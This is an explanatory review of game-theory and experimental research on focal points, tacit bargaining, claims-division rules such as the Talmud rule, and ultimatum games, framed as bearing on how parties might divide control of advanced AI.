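# How People Divide Contested Resources Without an Agreed Rule: The Evidence on Focal Points and What It Predicts for Control of Advanced AI

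## What a focal point is, and the rules by which a resource can be divided

A focal point is an outcome that each party expects the others to expect, because something they all notice makes it stand out. Economists use the idea to explain how people settle on one division of money, land or authority when many would be acceptable and nobody has the power to impose one. When two strangers must split a sum without conferring, most choose half each. Armies tend to stop at rivers, and governments sharing a bill often each pay the same percentage of national income. Equal shares, shares in proportion to some claim, round numbers and old boundaries can all be focal points, and they frequently favour different divisions of the same resource.

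The problem arises for advanced AI because companies, states and publics all claim shares of the profits or control, and no institution has the authority to assign them. If these parties settle at all, they will have to converge on a division themselves.

### Why self-interest does not select a division

Bargaining theorists reduce the problem to a demand game, which the mathematician John Nash introduced in 1953. Two players have a sum of money, M, to divide. Without talking, each demands an amount, x₁ or x₂. If the demands add up to no more than M, both players receive what they asked for. Otherwise, each receives only a disagreement payoff, v₁ or v₂, which is what that player gets without an agreement.

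If two players are dividing $100 and both get nothing when their demands exceed that total, a player who expects the other to demand $70 does best by demanding $30. Demanding $29 would give up a dollar, and demanding $31 would lose everything. Likewise, $70 is the best demand for a player who expects the other to demand $30. The 70–30 split is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing their demand alone. The same is true of all 101 ways to divide the $100 exactly in whole dollars, including 50–50 and 99–1. *A note on the risk dominance of the Nash demand game* (Kamijo, 2023) gives the general condition that the demands x₁ and x₂ add up to the total M and each player gets at least the disagreement payoff. Some equilibria are wasteful. If both players demand the full $100, both get nothing, and neither can gain by lowering their demand alone. Players who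 want more money have a reason to fit their demands to each other's, but that motive gives them no way of knowing what the other will demand.

One response is to pick an equilibrium by formula. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) derives the Nash bargaining solution both from a set of axioms and from a model of the negotiation. The solution is the division that maximises the product of the two players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. If the players value every dollar equally, that product is (x₁ − v₁)(x₂ − v₂), where x is the amount a player receives under the division and v is the amount that player would get without an agreement. When they are dividing $100 and neither gets anything without an agreement, an even split gives a product of 50 × 50 = 2,500, and an 80–20 split gives 80 × 20 = 1,600.

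The Nash product reflects how risky each division is to aim for. If both players are unsure whether to aim for 80–20 or 50–50, player 1 can safely ask for $50, which is compatible with either demand by player 2. Asking for $80 is worthwhile only if the chance that player 2 will ask for $20 is above 62.5 percent. Player 2 can safely ask for $20, and asking for $50 is worthwhile if the chance that player 1 will ask for $50 is above 40 percent. Because holding out for $50 takes less confidence than holding out for $80, 50–50 "risk-dominates" 80–20 under a criterion developed by the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. Kamijo proves that in the demand game the division with the largest Nash product risk-dominates every other division, provided that no other division has an equally large product.

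### Schelling's answer

The economist Schelling (1980) looked for the answer outside the payoffs in *Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. In one of his puzzles, two people parachute into unfamiliar country and must meet quickly without communicating. Each has a map and knows that the other has one, but neither knows where the other landed. Guessing where the other will go does not help much, because each will go wherever they expect the other to go. They need a spot that both can see is the obvious one. On one map, seven of the eight people Schelling asked met at the bridge. It also mattered whether a conspicuous spot was the only one of its kind. When a map showed a single house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads picked four different ones.

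If the parachutists dislike walking, the one who landed closer to the bridge gets the better deal. The other still walks there because he cannot propose a fairer spot. In another version, player A knew where B was, B did not know where A was, and both knew this. Nearly all the people in A's position walked the whole distance, and most in B's position sat and waited.

Schelling concluded from such cases that a party will often accept the worse share when the available cue favours the other side. "Beggars cannot be choosers about the source of their signal," he wrote. In one game with money payoffs, two players each chose heads or tails. Matching on heads paid $3 to A and $2 to B, matching on tails paid the reverse, and a mismatch paid nothing. Of the 22 people in each role, 16 in A's and 15 in B's chose heads, although matching on heads paid B less. Given how the A players chose, a B player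 could expect about $1.45 from heads and 82 cents from tails. The samples were small, and Schelling himself described them as unscientific.

Accepting less in this way requires no generosity. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives an example in which two people near an asset must each decide whether to claim it or defer. The asset is worth 99 to whoever gets it, but if both claim it, each loses 1 in the fight. A person who expects the other to claim will defer, because deferring yields 0 and claiming yields −1. The expectation that the first person owns the asset is therefore self-enforcing, and so is the expectation that the second person does. If they share neither expectation, the only remaining equilibrium is for each to claim 99 percent of the time, which gives both an expected gain of zero. A shared idea of who has the just claim can lead them to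 one of the first two outcomes, even if neither cares about justice.

Schelling's tax problem is a case where his account and Nash's give different answers. Two people with incomes of $100 and $150 must together pay $25 in tax, and each writes down a share without consulting the other. If the shares fall short of $25, each must pay the full $25. This has the same strategic structure as the demand game, with a $25 refund in place of the $100, and for players who value every dollar alike the Nash solution is $12.50 each. But seven of the ten people with the lower income and five of the six with the higher one chose a $10–$15 split, in proportion to income. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most respondents chose an equal split. The incomes did not affect the payoffs, but they guided most people's choices when no other details competed with them.

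Harsanyi and Selten wanted a rule for selecting one equilibrium in every game from the payoffs alone, without such details. Schelling replied, by Myerson's account, that any theorist can regard their own rule as self-enforcing once everyone accepts it. On this view, Nash's formula is another possible focal point, and its influence depends on whether the parties expect one another to use it.

In the cases so far, the players could not talk to each other. Game theorists call this tacit bargaining, as opposed to explicit bargaining, in which the parties can exchange offers or messages. Schelling argued that cues still matter when the parties can talk. Suppose two players negotiate freely until midnight, when a referee checks whether their current offers are compatible. Changing an offer takes some time, so each player has a last moment to do it, and neither can see the other's final offer at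 that point. The open negotiation therefore ends in a silent demand game. If both players know how that game will come out, neither has reason to accept less beforehand.

Schelling thought talk still matters, because it can change which cues are available at the end of a negotiation. Suppose two players must agree on exactly who gets which of 100 equally valuable objects. If one player has already listed the 80 they want, that list may be the only complete proposal the two could still converge on, which benefits the player who made it. Negotiators also need a credible place to stop conceding. One who comes down from 60 percent to 50 can plausibly hold there, while one who comes down to 49 looks ready to keep going. Schelling therefore argued that much of the skill in bargaining lies in preparation. Whether a committee thinks of its costs as "dues" or "taxes", and which national statistics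 its staff bring, may shape the result before anyone makes an offer.

### Payoffs and labels

Schelling asked 40 people to claim part of $100 in a silent game, and 36 claimed $50. They may have done so because they expected the other player to claim $50, as the theory predicts, but they may also have disliked unequal outcomes, felt guilty about taking more, or followed a norm of sharing equally. The result is therefore not strong evidence for the theory.

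*Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) distinguishes two sources of prominence. A payoff-based focal point stands out because of the amounts the parties receive. The usual example is the equal split; another, where totals differ, is the division with the largest total. A label-based focal point stands out because of a name, position or precedent that does not affect payoffs. Suppose two players can agree only on a large share for one and a small share for the other, and the experimenter has named them King and Duke. Both may expect King to get the large share. Theories of self-interest or fairness that look only at payoffs predict that swapping the names will not change behaviour. If it does, the players must be using the names to coordinate. Players in Schelling's heads-or-tails game also coordinate on a label, since hardly anyone likes heads enough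 to give up a dollar for it.

Focal points are sometimes hard to separate from ideas of fairness. Isoni and colleagues note that a precedent or an entitlement is easy to notice but may also strike people as a good reason for a larger share. In the tax problem, for example, the incomes do not change the game, yet many people think the richer person ought to pay more. Self-interest can also outweigh the effect of labels. In the experiments that Isoni and colleagues survey, labels have less effect as the gap between the two shares widens. So the clearest evidence for focal points comes from labels that matter little in real disputes, while the effects of the cues negotiators invoke most often, such as equality and past contributions, are the hardest to separate from a sense of fairness.

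### Rules for dividing among unequal claims

When the parties' claims differ in size, an equal split is no longer the only simple division. In a claims problem, the recognised claims add up to more than there is to share. E is the amount available (the estate), cᵢ is the claim of party i, and C is the total of the claims, so C > E. A rule must divide the whole estate and give each party between zero and its full claim. *New empirical insights into conflicting claims problems* (Giménez-Gómez, Marco-Gil and Sánchez-García, 2022) names four rules as the most prominent in the literature.

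- Under the proportional rule, each party receives the same fraction of its claim: λcᵢ, where λ = E/C.
- Under constrained equal awards, everyone receives the same amount, except that no one receives more than its claim: the smaller of cᵢ and μ, where μ is the number that makes the awards add up to E.
- Under constrained equal losses, everyone falls short of its claim by the same amount, except that no one receives less than zero: the larger of 0 and cᵢ − μ, where μ again makes the awards add up to E.
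- The Talmud rule changes method at the halfway point. If E is at most C/2, it applies constrained equal awards as if every claim were half its size. If E is larger, each party first receives half its claim, and constrained equal losses, applied to the other halves, divides what remains.

The standard example comes from the Talmud, the ancient compendium of Jewish law. A man dies owing three creditors 100, 200 and 300, and leaves an estate of 200. The debts total 600, so the proportional rule pays each creditor a third of their claim. The equal-awards rule pays each 66.7, which is less than the smallest claim, so the cap has no effect. Under the equal-losses rule, the creditors must share a shortfall of 400. An equal share would be 133.3, more than the smallest creditor was owed, so that creditor gets nothing and the other two lose 150 each, receiving 50 and 150. Under the Talmud rule, awards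 are capped at half of each claim, or 50, 100 and 150, because the estate is less than half the total debt. The smallest creditor gets 50 and the other two get 75 each.

| Rule | Claim of 100 | Claim of 200 | Claim of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained equal awards | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Proportional | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100 |
| Constrained equal losses | 0 | 50 | 150 |
| Talmud | 50 | 75 | 75 |

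The last row reproduces the Talmud's figures, which puzzled commentators for some 1,500 years. When the estate is 100, each creditor gets 33.3, which looks like equal division. When it is 300, they get 50, 100 and 150, which looks proportional. The figures for 200 fit neither rule. *How the Talmud Divides an Estate Among Creditors* (Schecter, 2012) recounts how the mathematicians Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler found the common principle in the 1980s in another Talmudic case. Two people hold a garment; one claims all of it and the other claims half. The second concedes that half belongs to the first, so only the other half is in dispute. They split that half equally, which gives the first person three-quarters of the garment and the second one-quarter.

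The same reasoning fits every pair of creditors. With an estate of 200, the creditors owed 100 and 200 receive 125 between them. The first can claim at most 100 of this and so concedes 25 to the second. They split the other 100 equally and end up with 50 and 75, as the Talmud awards. Aumann and Maschler proved that in any claims problem exactly one division passes this test for all pairs. The rule also treats gains and losses alike. If the estate were 400, which is 200 short of the total owed, the three creditors would lose 50, 75 and 75.

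Three of the four rules treat claimants equally in some respect. The proportional rule equalises the fraction of each claim that is paid, constrained equal awards the amount each claimant receives, and constrained equal losses the amount each forgoes. An appeal to equality therefore does not settle a dispute over unequal claims. In the example, the smallest creditor does best under constrained equal awards, the middle creditor under the Talmud rule, and the largest under constrained equal losses.

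The rules also differ in how much a creditor can gain by exaggerating a claim. Suppose the largest creditor's true claim is 200, the size of the whole estate, and the creditor inflates it to 300. The award rises from 80 to 100 under the proportional rule and from 100 to 150 under constrained equal losses. It stays the same under the other two rules because neither counts any part of a claim above the size of the estate.

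Bankruptcy courts overwhelmingly use the proportional rule. Büyükboyacı, Gürdal and colleagues (2019), in *An Experimental Study of the Investment Implications of Bankruptcy Laws*, call it the universal norm, although it applies only within a class of creditors, after those with higher priority have collected in full. All four formulas take the claims as given. A court can decide which debts are valid before it divides anything, but parties without a court have to settle whose claims count, and for how much, before they can apply any of the formulas. They may disagree about that as sharply as about the rule.

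### Disagreement payoffs, unanimity and majority

What the parties could get by walking away also limits how they can divide a resource. Suppose two parties are dividing 100, and that without an agreement one would get 60 and the other 10. An equal split is no longer an equilibrium, because the first party would rather have 60 than 50. Any division that gives the first party between 60 and 90 remains possible, and several focal points fall in that range. One is to give each party its disagreement payoff and split the remaining 30 equally, which leaves them with 75 and 25. This is also the Nash solution for parties who value every unit alike. Another is to divide the whole 100 in proportion to the disagreement payoffs, which gives about 86 and 14.

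These calculations assume that everyone knows what will happen if talks fail. Schelling pointed out that solutions like Nash's need that outcome to be unambiguous, and that the rules of a game do not always specify it. If failure only leads to further moves, such as a price war or a race to seize territory, then what each party gets without an agreement depends on how they all act next.

With three or more parties, the result also depends on how many must consent. Under unanimity, each party has a veto, so none has to accept less than its disagreement payoff, and the demand game still has many equilibria. Under majority rule, no single party has a veto. Three voters dividing 100 can pass 50–50–0 with two votes. Those two voters form a minimum winning coalition, a group with just enough votes to pass a division, and such a coalition can leave everyone else with nothing.

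Majority rule also makes every division vulnerable, because someone always holds a positive share that the other two voters can vote to take. The excluded voter can offer one of the winners 60 and keep 40, and the new pair has the votes to pass it. Even an equal three-way split can be overturned, because any two voters can take the third's 33.3 and share it. To settle such a game, a cue must give the voters a common expectation about both who will join the coalition and how its members will share.

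## Dividing between two parties who cannot communicate

Schelling's evidence came from small, informal trials. Economists have since run the same kinds of silent game in laboratories and paid players according to their results. In the simplest, the pure coordination game, two players see the same options and each picks one. If their picks match, both earn the same amount, whichever option they chose. Otherwise, neither earns anything. Doing better than chance therefore depends on both players noticing the same label.

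The economists Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden published an influential set of these games in 1994. In some of them, two players saw circles and squares scattered over a grid, and each tried to match the other's assignment of circles to squares. Two useful rules were closeness, which assigns each circle to the nearest square, and accession, which keeps a cluster of circles together. Later experiments have repeated and extended these results. In a 2020 review, Isoni and colleagues concluded that players easily find focal points when their interests coincide.

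Experimenters usually measure success by the expected coordination rate, the probability that two participants drawn at random chose the same option. If 76 percent choose X and 24 percent choose Y, the rate is 0.76² + 0.24², or about 64 percent. If each player tossed a coin, the rate would be 50 percent.

### A conflict worth ten cents

Those percentages come from *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008). When a match paid each player $5, the label X was conspicuous enough to produce the 64 percent rate. The experimenters then changed the payoffs so that matching on one letter paid $5.10 to the first player and $5 to the second, and matching on the other letter paid the reverse. Game theorists call this a battle of the sexes, a game in which both players want to match but each prefers a different match. The expected coordination rate fell to 38 percent,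 well below the 50 percent that coin tosses would achieve. It was 46 percent with payoffs of $6 and $5, and 47 percent with $10 and $5.

Players failed to coordinate for different reasons depending on the size of the payoff gap. In the ten-cent game, X still attracted 52 percent of all choices, but the 38 percent coordination rate implies that only about one-quarter of the players it favoured chose it, compared with about three-quarters of the others. Many players were apparently offering the other person the extra ten cents, and when both did so, they failed to coordinate. Researchers call this the "after you" effect. When the gap was $1 or $5, coordination failed because most players in both roles went for their own larger payoff.

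This was a serious problem for Schelling's account. He had expected conflict to matter little when the two players' gains from agreeing were much larger than the difference between the agreements. Here the gain from agreeing was at least $5 and the difference was ten cents.

### The bargaining table

Choosing between X and Y, however, does not much resemble bargaining in a real dispute, where people usually claim particular things and succeed by claiming different ones. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013) designed a game around that difference in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*.

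Two players see a nine-by-nine grid on a screen, which the experimenters call the bargaining table. One player has a base on the left and the other has a base on the right. Discs marked with amounts of money lie on some of the other squares. Each player claims discs without seeing which ones the other claims. If they claim no disc in common, each player earns only the value of the discs they claimed. If they both claim even one of the same discs, neither earns anything.

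Suppose there are two discs, worth £6 and £5. Claiming neither earns nothing, and claiming both pays only if the other player claims neither. Each player therefore has to choose one disc, so the game has the same structure as the choice between X and Y. In one version, each disc lies closer to one of the bases, so the players can coordinate by each taking the nearer disc. In the control version, both discs lie in the middle column, equally far from both bases, so that rule doesn't help them coordinate.

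The experimenters measured efficiency, the share of the money on the table that the players could expect to earn between them.

| Values of the two discs | No closeness cue | Closeness cue |
|---|---|---|
| £5 and £5 | 46.7% | 84.4% |
| £6 and £5 | 48.6% | 64.8% |
| £8 and £3 | 45.7% | 51.4% |
| £10 and £1 | 35.0% | 36.9% |

The cue added almost 38 percentage points when the discs were equal in value. It added 16 when they were worth £6 and £5, which means that many players accepted the £5 disc because it was nearer. The benefit shrank to about 6 points at £8 and £3. At £10 and £1 the difference was no longer statistically significant, and players did worse than if each had picked a disc at random, because too many of them went for the £10.

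Isoni and colleagues also used tables with four or eight discs. Adding discs rapidly increases the number of possible claims, but taking everything on one's own side remains just as easy to think of. Efficiency was again substantially higher when the layout suggested a division. Players could also be cautious in a way the two-disc game does not allow, by less often claiming the discs near the middle, where a clash was more likely.

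Conflict weakens the influence of a label in both kinds of game, but less at the bargaining table. One possible reason is that X and Y have no connection with either player, while a disc can seem to belong to the player beside it. The experiment does not establish whether this sense of ownership matters more than the act of claiming. The result applies to silent claims. When the experimenters later let players exchange live offers, closeness had only a secondary influence.

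### Equality, contributions and the players' roles

In a 1992 experiment described in a review by Isoni and colleagues, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden tested whether unequal contributions would serve as a cue in a £10 version of Nash's demand game. Each player received four random cards from a set of four aces and four twos. The four aces together were worth £10, and any other combination was worthless. Unless one player held all four aces, the two had to pool their cards to get the money. Each then demanded a share. Chance decided who held the aces, and a player with one ace could block a deal just as a player with three could.

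When the players held two aces each, 95 percent asked for £5. When one player held three aces and the other held one, about half in each position still asked for £5. Among the players with one ace, 33 percent asked for £2.50, in proportion to what they had put in. But only 12 percent of those with three aces asked for the matching £7.50, while 24 percent asked for £6, a round number between the equal and proportional shares.

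The players with three aces had good reason to ask for only £5. That demand would have succeeded against at least 81 percent of the players with one ace, for an average of at least £4.05. Asking for £7.50 could have succeeded against at most 52 percent, for an average of no more than £3.90. Asking for £6 was worse still, because it worked only if the other player asked for £4 or less. The aces led many people away from demanding an equal split, but did not lead both sides to the same unequal one.

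Players may also have to choose between equality and a larger total. Zoe Bett, Anders Poulsen and Odile Poulsen (2016) offered pairs a choice between an option that paid 7 to one player and 6 to the other and one that paid 6 to each. In each role, 60 percent of players chose the first option, which leaves neither player worse off than the second, and 40 percent chose the equal one. At those rates, two players would match only 52 percent of the time, although each option has an obvious argument in its favour.

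Cues about the players themselves have sometimes worked much better. Russell Cooper and colleagues (1993) studied a game that gave one player 600 points and the other 200 if they coordinated. In the basic version, pairs reached the first player's preferred outcome only 19 percent of the time. The experimenters then made small changes that drew attention to the first player.

- They let the first player end the game at once with 100 points for each. This was no threat, since either agreement would have paid the first player more, but the pairs now reached that player's preferred outcome 63 percent of the time.
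- They had the first player move first, without showing the move to the second player. The figure was 62 percent.
- They let the first player send a message about the choice they planned to make, which did not bind them to it. The figure was 96 percent.

In the last version, only one person could speak, and nothing forced that person to keep their word. That one-way communication was enough to settle which of the two would get three times as much as the other.

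Håkan Holm (2000) told players in a battle of the sexes game whether they faced a man or a woman. In Sweden, both men and women went for the larger share more often when they faced a woman. This helped a man and a woman to coordinate, with the woman getting the smaller share, but two women who followed the pattern would clash. In an American sample, only women showed the pattern. The pattern is also hard to interpret as a pure focal point, because the players may have been acting on their attitudes to men and women. Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing found with Indian and American players that nationality can matter too.

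Isoni and colleagues suggest that labels attached to players may be more effective than labels attached to options, possibly because they directly identify who gets more. Nobody has tested that explanation properly.

### Attempts to limit the damage from conflict

In a battle of the sexes, unlike a pure coordination game, the players want different outcomes, and whatever they agree on leaves one of them with less than the other. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) separate these two features in *The pizza night game*. A couple must meet for dinner but cannot communicate. If she prefers pizza and he prefers steak, they have a conflict of interest. On pizza night, they choose between two equally good pizzerias. She enjoys pizza more than he does, so she will have the better evening at either one, but neither of them cares which they choose.

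In the laboratory version, each disc had one value for the first player and another for the second, and the same player gained more whichever agreement they reached. People agreed more often in this game than in the battle of the sexes, even when one received £17 and the other £4. The experimenters concluded that conflict of interest is the main barrier to coordination and that inequality alone does not stop people from using a label. They were slightly more cautious in a later review, because agreement was still less common than in pure coordination games. People seem fairly willing to accept the smaller share when no available agreement would give them the larger one, and less willing when one would.

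Hiding the conflict might help if open conflict is the obstacle. Negotiators often do not know exactly what a deal is worth to the other side, and Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining*, suspected that laboratory games made the conflict unrealistically plain. They used two discs, each worth either a higher or a lower amount to each player, such as £11 or £10. In one condition, players saw only their own values, so they could not tell whether the other player preferred the same disc. In another, they did not know which disc was worth more to either player.

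Neither condition worked as the experimenters had expected. Players who knew only their own values coordinated no better than players in an open conflict, and possibly worse. They found it hard to ignore which disc was worth more to them, although this information could not help them coordinate. If both players always take the disc they value more, they agree only half the time. Players who did not know which disc was which did better, but still coordinated less well than players in a pure coordination game.

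Larger stakes do not solve the problem either. In *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, Parravano and Poulsen (2015) had 288 students choose once between A and B. With equal payoffs of 50p, £5 or £15, the expected coordination rates were 75, 72 and 96 percent, so the largest prize did make players more likely to choose the same label. With payoffs of 50p and 60p, £5 and £6, or £15 and £18, the expected rate was 50 percent at every level. But raising the stakes also widened the gap between the two players' payoffs from 10p to £3. A game with payoffs of £15 and £16 would show whether a large prize helps when the gap stays small, but Parravano and Poulsen did not run one.

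Many of Schelling's examples involve governments and committees, and a group might notice a cue that one person would miss. *Group behaviour in tacit coordination games with focal points* (Sitzia and Zheng, 2019) compared 48 individuals with 50 teams of two. Teammates discussed each game by text and had to agree on a choice. One game used a simplified bargaining table. The other, introduced by Crawford and colleagues, showed a pie with one red slice and two white ones, and the players had to choose the same slice. Players choosing at random would coordinate 33 percent of the time in the pie game and 50 percent of the time at the table.

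| Payoffs from coordinating | Pie, individuals | Pie, teams | Table, individuals | Table, teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £5 and £5 | 70% | 96% | 73% | 88% |
| £5.10 and £5 | 36% | 60% | 63% | 68% |
| £6 and £5 | 44% | 54% | 55% | 60% |
| £8 and £3 | 42% | 46% | 54% | 55% |
| £10 and £1 | 32% | 31% | 48% | 30% |

Teams did better than individuals when interests coincided, and in the pie game they also did much better when the conflict was worth 10p. In the table game, the only clear difference when interests conflicted favored individuals. With discs worth £10 and £1, 88 percent of the teams near the £10 disc claimed it. Only 24 percent of the teams near the £1 disc settled for it, and the rest also went for the £10. Among individuals, 46 percent settled for £1. This fits a wider finding in experimental psychology that groups tend to compete harder than individuals. Discussion seems to make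 a cue easier to find, but it does not make a group more willing to accept the smaller amount.

Making the cue harder to miss has helped somewhat. Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022), in *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, varied the number of slices in the pie from two to eleven but kept only one red. Players chose red about 20 percent more often with eleven slices than with two, both when their interests coincided and when they conflicted. Conflict still lowered the number of red choices. The extra slices also made little difference in most of the games where one agreement was more unequal than the other or had a larger total, as is usual in real negotiations. When the same people saw all four pies, they chose red more often in nearly every game, whatever the number of slices. They may have carried the idea over from an obvious case to the less obvious ones.

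### How the players may be reasoning

One of economists' two main explanations of these results is level-k reasoning. It starts from a naive player, at level 0, who leans towards the option that pays them more and uses labels only to break ties. Each higher-level player makes the best reply to a player one level below. In a pure coordination game every option pays the same, so the label breaks the tie and players at every level follow it. Any difference in payoffs removes the tie, so the label no longer affects anyone's choice.

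The theory can also explain why players in the ten-cent game so often conceded the larger payoff. Let L be the larger payoff and S the smaller, and suppose a player thinks the other will go for L with probability p. Conceding earns S with probability p, and holding out earns L with probability 1 − p. Conceding is therefore better when p is greater than L/(L + S), which is 50.5 percent for payoffs of $5.10 and $5, and 54.5 percent for $6 and $5. A level-1 player who puts p at 52 percent will concede in the first game and hold out in the second. If most people reason at level 1, this produces the reversal that Crawford and colleagues saw.

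But level-k reasoning cannot explain the results of the bargaining table experiment. If players ignore labels and a fraction q of them hold out, a pair agrees only when one player holds out and the other concedes. The probability of that is 2q(1 − q), which is never more than one half. When the discs were worth £6 and £5, pairs with a closeness cue agreed 64.8 percent of the time.

In team reasoning, players look for the pair of choices that would be best for the two of them together, and each plays their part in it. If a label picks out one agreement, a team reasoner follows it even when it favours the other player. This resembles Schelling's own view and explains why players can coordinate on closeness, but it does not by itself explain why ten cents makes so much difference.

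In one study that Isoni and colleagues discuss, players chose among three options, two of which paid (10, 9) and (9, 10). When the third paid (9, 9), 69 percent of players chose it, although level-k reasoning implies that nobody above level 0 should. When it paid (9, 8), only 5.6 percent chose it, although it was still the only option whose payoffs did not mirror another's. Players were willing to give up a little to coordinate on an equal outcome, but not on one that was merely unique, so it is difficult to rule out a taste for equality as part of the explanation.

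Other evidence suggests that people use a mixture of level-k and team reasoning. Jonas van Elten and Stefan Penczynski studied communication within teams and found level-k reasoning more often in games with a conflict of interest and team reasoning more often in pure coordination games. In *Focal Points Revisited*, Bardsley and Ule tested a simpler individual explanation, that people make the best reply to someone who chooses at random, but their results did not fit it.

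*Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2025) separated the two explanations by changing one rule of the bargaining table. If both players claimed the same disc, neither got it, but each kept the discs that only they had claimed. Under this rule, claiming every disc is at least as good for a player as any other choice, whatever the other player does. Players who each look for their own best reply should therefore claim every disc, and if both do, both get nothing. Players who reason as a team should each claim about half.

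The 100 participants each played 24 of these games, in sessions that ran alongside those of the 2013 experiment. Depending on the game, between 35 and 63 percent of them claimed everything. Forty-one people did so in more than half of their games. Another 45 usually claimed one of the two shares in the most equal division that used up all the discs. Most people changed their approach at least once.

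Those who claimed a share also tended to follow the closeness cue. In games where closeness favoured one player, 64 percent of the favoured players' claims for a share were for the larger one, and 68 percent of the other players' claims for a share were for the smaller one. Across all players, including those who claimed everything, the expected payoff was £2.47 for favoured players and £2.01 for the others. Efficiency was only slightly higher with the cue (43 percent) than without it (40 percent), because the players who claimed everything destroyed so much of the value.

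Dislike of inequality does not explain well why players settled for the smaller share. Suppose the discs are worth £8 and £3, and you expect the other player to claim the £8 disc. If you claim only the £3 disc, you end up £5 behind. If you claim both, the £8 disc is lost, so you still get £3 but the other player gets nothing. Someone who mainly minds being worse off than the other player should therefore claim both. Team reasoning explains the restraint well, though the wording may also have nudged some people, since the instructions described the game as an opportunity to agree.

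*Bargaining over communal endowments after prior interaction* found that interacting beforehand was enough to make people more likely to use team reasoning in a later conflict.

### The limits of two-player evidence

All of these games have two sides. Sitzia and Zheng's team games involved four people, but only two choices that had to fit together. Adding parties makes silent coordination harder even when nobody's interests conflict. If each player independently chooses X with 76 percent probability, all players make the same choice 64 percent of the time with two players, 45 percent with three, and 25 percent with five. The closeness rule also becomes less useful, because a third base may be as near to a disc as one of the others.

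Each side also has a veto in these games, so players never have to consider who will join a coalition. Most participants were students, and several experiments took place at the same British university. Players usually learned nothing about the results until the end, so they could not build up a precedent, as parties that deal with each other repeatedly can.

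## Ultimatum games and open negotiation between two parties

In the silent games, each player had to guess what the other player would claim. In most negotiations, at least one side hears an offer before deciding. Economists study the simplest case, a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects. If the responder accepts, they split the money that way, and if not, neither gets anything.

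### The prediction and the results

Suppose the sum is $10, divided in whole dollars. A responder who cares only about money prefers $1 to nothing and will accept it. A proposer who expects this offers $1 at most and keeps the rest. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction, because it starts from the last decision and works back to the first.

The ultimatum game has as many Nash equilibria as the demand game. If a responder plans to refuse anything below $5, the proposer does best by offering $5, and the plan costs the responder nothing as long as the proposer makes that offer. The same is true of a plan to refuse anything below $3 or $8. Backward induction rules these equilibria out because they depend on a threat that a self-interested responder would not carry out. A responder who had planned to refuse anything below $5 would still accept $4 if the only alternative were nothing.

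Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982), in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, tested the prediction with small sums in German marks. Falk gives the main figures in his lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*. Seven of the 21 proposers offered exactly half, and the average offer was 37 percent. When experienced players tried the game a week later, only two of 21 offered half and the average fell to 32 percent, but responders rejected five of the 21 offers.

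Thousands of experiments followed. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) reports that average offers are usually between 40 and 50 percent and that half is the most common offer. Responders almost always accept such offers, but they rarely accept much less than 20 percent. The figures vary somewhat between societies. Practice does not bring people closer to the theory. In one experiment, participants who played 100 rounds against changing opponents quickly settled on equal shares.

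Backward induction also predicts poorly when the responder can reject the first offer and propose a split of the money that remains. If nine-tenths remains after a rejection, the responder could then claim nearly all of it, so the first proposer should ask for only a tenth. If only a tenth remains, the first proposer should ask for nine-tenths. Werner Güth and Reinhard Tietz ran both versions in the 1980s, and neither produced the predicted division. Eric Johnson and colleagues recorded what players looked up on their screens and found that many made their first offer without checking how much money later rounds would leave, so those players could not have been reasoning backwards from the end.

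### Why half is the usual offer

A selfish proposer might offer half out of fear of rejection. A proposer who offers 20 percent keeps 80 percent if the responder accepts, while one who offers half keeps 50 percent and is almost never rejected. The low offer earns more on average only if responders accept it more than 62.5 percent of the time, and they do not. Güth and Kocher note that, given how responders behave, proposers earn most by offering either half or about 40 percent.

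Experimenters can measure the effect of this fear by taking away the responder's ability to punish a low offer. In the dictator game, the recipient has no say, and people still give something away. In the "Yes-No" game, the responder accepts or rejects without seeing the offer, and so cannot reject only the low ones. Güth and Kocher report that proposers in the first Yes-No experiment offered less than in the ultimatum game but more than in the dictator game. Fear of rejection therefore explains part of what proposers offer, but some would share without it.

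Anger seems to be part of the reason responders give up money to punish a low offer. Responders who had to wait before answering rejected fewer unfair offers, and responders under severe time pressure at first rejected more. But a general dislike of unequal outcomes does not explain the behaviour well. In what Güth and colleagues call the generosity game, the proposer receives a fixed amount and chooses how large the total will be, with the rest going to the responder. Some proposers chose the total that made the two payments equal, but more chose the largest total available, even though it left them with much less than the responder. People who reject low offers may thus be willing to let someone else have more when it costs them nothing.

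Equal division also loses much of its appeal when players buy or earn their roles. Güth and Tietz auctioned the roles, and proposer sold for about twice as much as responder. Hardly anyone then split the money equally. Offers were around one-third, which matches the ratio of the prices. Equal splits also became less common when other experimenters gave the role of proposer to whoever had done better in a quiz. Half seems to be the obvious offer mainly when the players differ only in their roles.

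If an equal split attracts people because it is a focal point, a split that is almost equal should attract far fewer. Güth, Huck and Müller (2001), in *The relevance of equal splits in ultimatum games*, tested this with a game in which the proposer had only two options, one fair and one that strongly favoured the proposer. In some versions, the fair option slightly favoured one of the players. Proposers chose the fair option significantly less often in those versions, even though such a small change in the shares should have little effect on fear of rejection or dislike of inequality.

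A later attempt to replicate the result online did not support this interpretation. *The Relevance of Relative Position in Ultimatum Games* examined choices in forty such two-option games and found no sign that the equal split, or any other division, was especially salient. It did matter whether the fair option would change which player was ahead. People did not expect proposers to be generous when that would leave the proposer behind the responder. This could explain why the fair option lost support when it slightly favoured the responder, but it does not obviously explain why the option also lost support when it slightly favoured the proposer, who would have stayed ahead. The case for focal points in the ultimatum game therefore rests on a finding that may not be robust.

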